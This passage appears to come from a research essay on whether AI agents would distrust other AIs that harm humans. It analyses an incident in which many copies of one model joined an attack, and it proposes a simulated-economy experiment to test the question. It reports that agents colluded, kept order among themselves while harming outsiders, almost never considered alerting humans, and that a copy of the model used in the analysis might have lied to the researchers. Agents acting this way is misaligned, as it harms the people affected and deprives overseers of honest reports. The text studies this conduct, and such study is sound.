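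A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found that between three and six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered alerting humans. None of them did. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and some saw no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board, which the attackers were also using.

The figure for refusals is less reliable. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, so there may have been more refusals than the one they describe. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

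The agents were much better at making rules for one another. They developed signals for claiming shared equipment, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. Agents often respected these signals, and some complained when others ignored them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them. These rules did not help people outside the group, except in a few cases such as the vetoed email. This is fairly close to what exclusion would look like, with agents keeping order among themselves while harming an outsider counts as breaking an obligation to almost nobody.

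However, the agents were not rivals. They all came from one developer, and about 95% of them were copies of a single research model. They had the same goal, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. One researcher said OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may have made them more likely to accept assignments from each other.

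An agent would also have gained nothing by shunning the attackers. Unlike B, the agents had no property to protect, and they had little reason to fear one another. Their behaviour is therefore a warning about what many copies of one model might do together, but it is much weaker evidence about how B and C would respond to A.

### An experiment on the whole argument

Present models pose difficulties beyond this incident. They learned human norms from human writing, and developers have trained most of them to avoid harming people. If a model condemned A for robbing the city, it might be repeating what a person would say, or it might care about the residents. The protective argument is supposed to apply to AIs that do neither. Present models also have no lasting holdings. A model that trusts a cheat in a game loses some points, and the next conversation usually starts from scratch. Most models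 are also not independent of their developers.

Experimenters could remove some of these obstacles with a simulated economy. They would build the agents on models from several developers and give each agent its own account, which would carry over between rounds and limit what the agent could afford to do. An agent would succeed only by increasing its own account, so one that chose its partners badly would stay poorer. The humans could be paid volunteers who lost a little real money whenever an agent cheated them. The experimenters would compensate them afterwards.

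Before each deal, an agent would choose a partner after seeing how the candidates had treated humans and how they had treated AIs. Some candidates would have cheated only humans, some only AIs, some both and some neither. The most important comparison is between candidates that had cheated nobody and those that had cheated only humans. If agents chose both equally often, that would mean they don't trust an AI less for cheating humans.

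The terms agents demanded would be more informative than their choices alone. In the original deal between A and B, each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of betrayal made the deal worth 0.25 less to B. If agents offered this deal asked for an extra 0.25 from a partner that had cheated humans, they would be acting as if its record made betrayal 10 percentage points more likely. B inferred about the same increase after A harmed the city in the first calculation.

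Some agents might refuse to deal with a cheat to avoid being betrayed, and others to punish it. To tell these motives apart, the experimenters could insure the agents against betrayal in some rounds. An insured agent that still turned down a profitable deal with a cheat would have to be punishing the cheat or siding with the humans.

Sympathy for humans is harder to remove. One way would be to replace the humans in some runs with very simple programs that own things but cannot retaliate, and that nobody has reason to care about. If agents avoided a partner that had robbed these programs, they would probably be judging its character by how it treated the weak. If they avoided only partners that had robbed humans, their training would be the more likely explanation, and an AI without that training might not react at all.

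The experimenters could also tell each agent how likely the others were to join a boycott. In the shunning game, B should have joined if it thought C's chance of joining was above two-thirds. Agents that joined at 75% and stayed out at 60% would be using the same reasoning. Agents that joined however unlikely the others were to do so would be acting on a norm.

The first stage would show what agents infer from a partner's record, but not whether those inferences are correct. A second stage would use real records. Models would first work for people who could neither detect cheating nor respond to it, and then deal with other AIs that were equally helpless. If the models that cheated people were also much more likely to cheat AIs, B would be right to worry about A. If they were not, many of them would be discriminating types, and rivals could learn very little from how they treated humans.

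An experiment like this would need only about 1,560 choices, with about 390 for each of four kinds of record. If agents chose a partner with a clean record half the time, 390 choices per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. The number of independent parties is a more serious limit. Thousands of choices by copies of one model would provide a lot of evidence about that model, but models from six developers would count as at most six independent parties, and probably fewer if the developers had trained them in similar ways.
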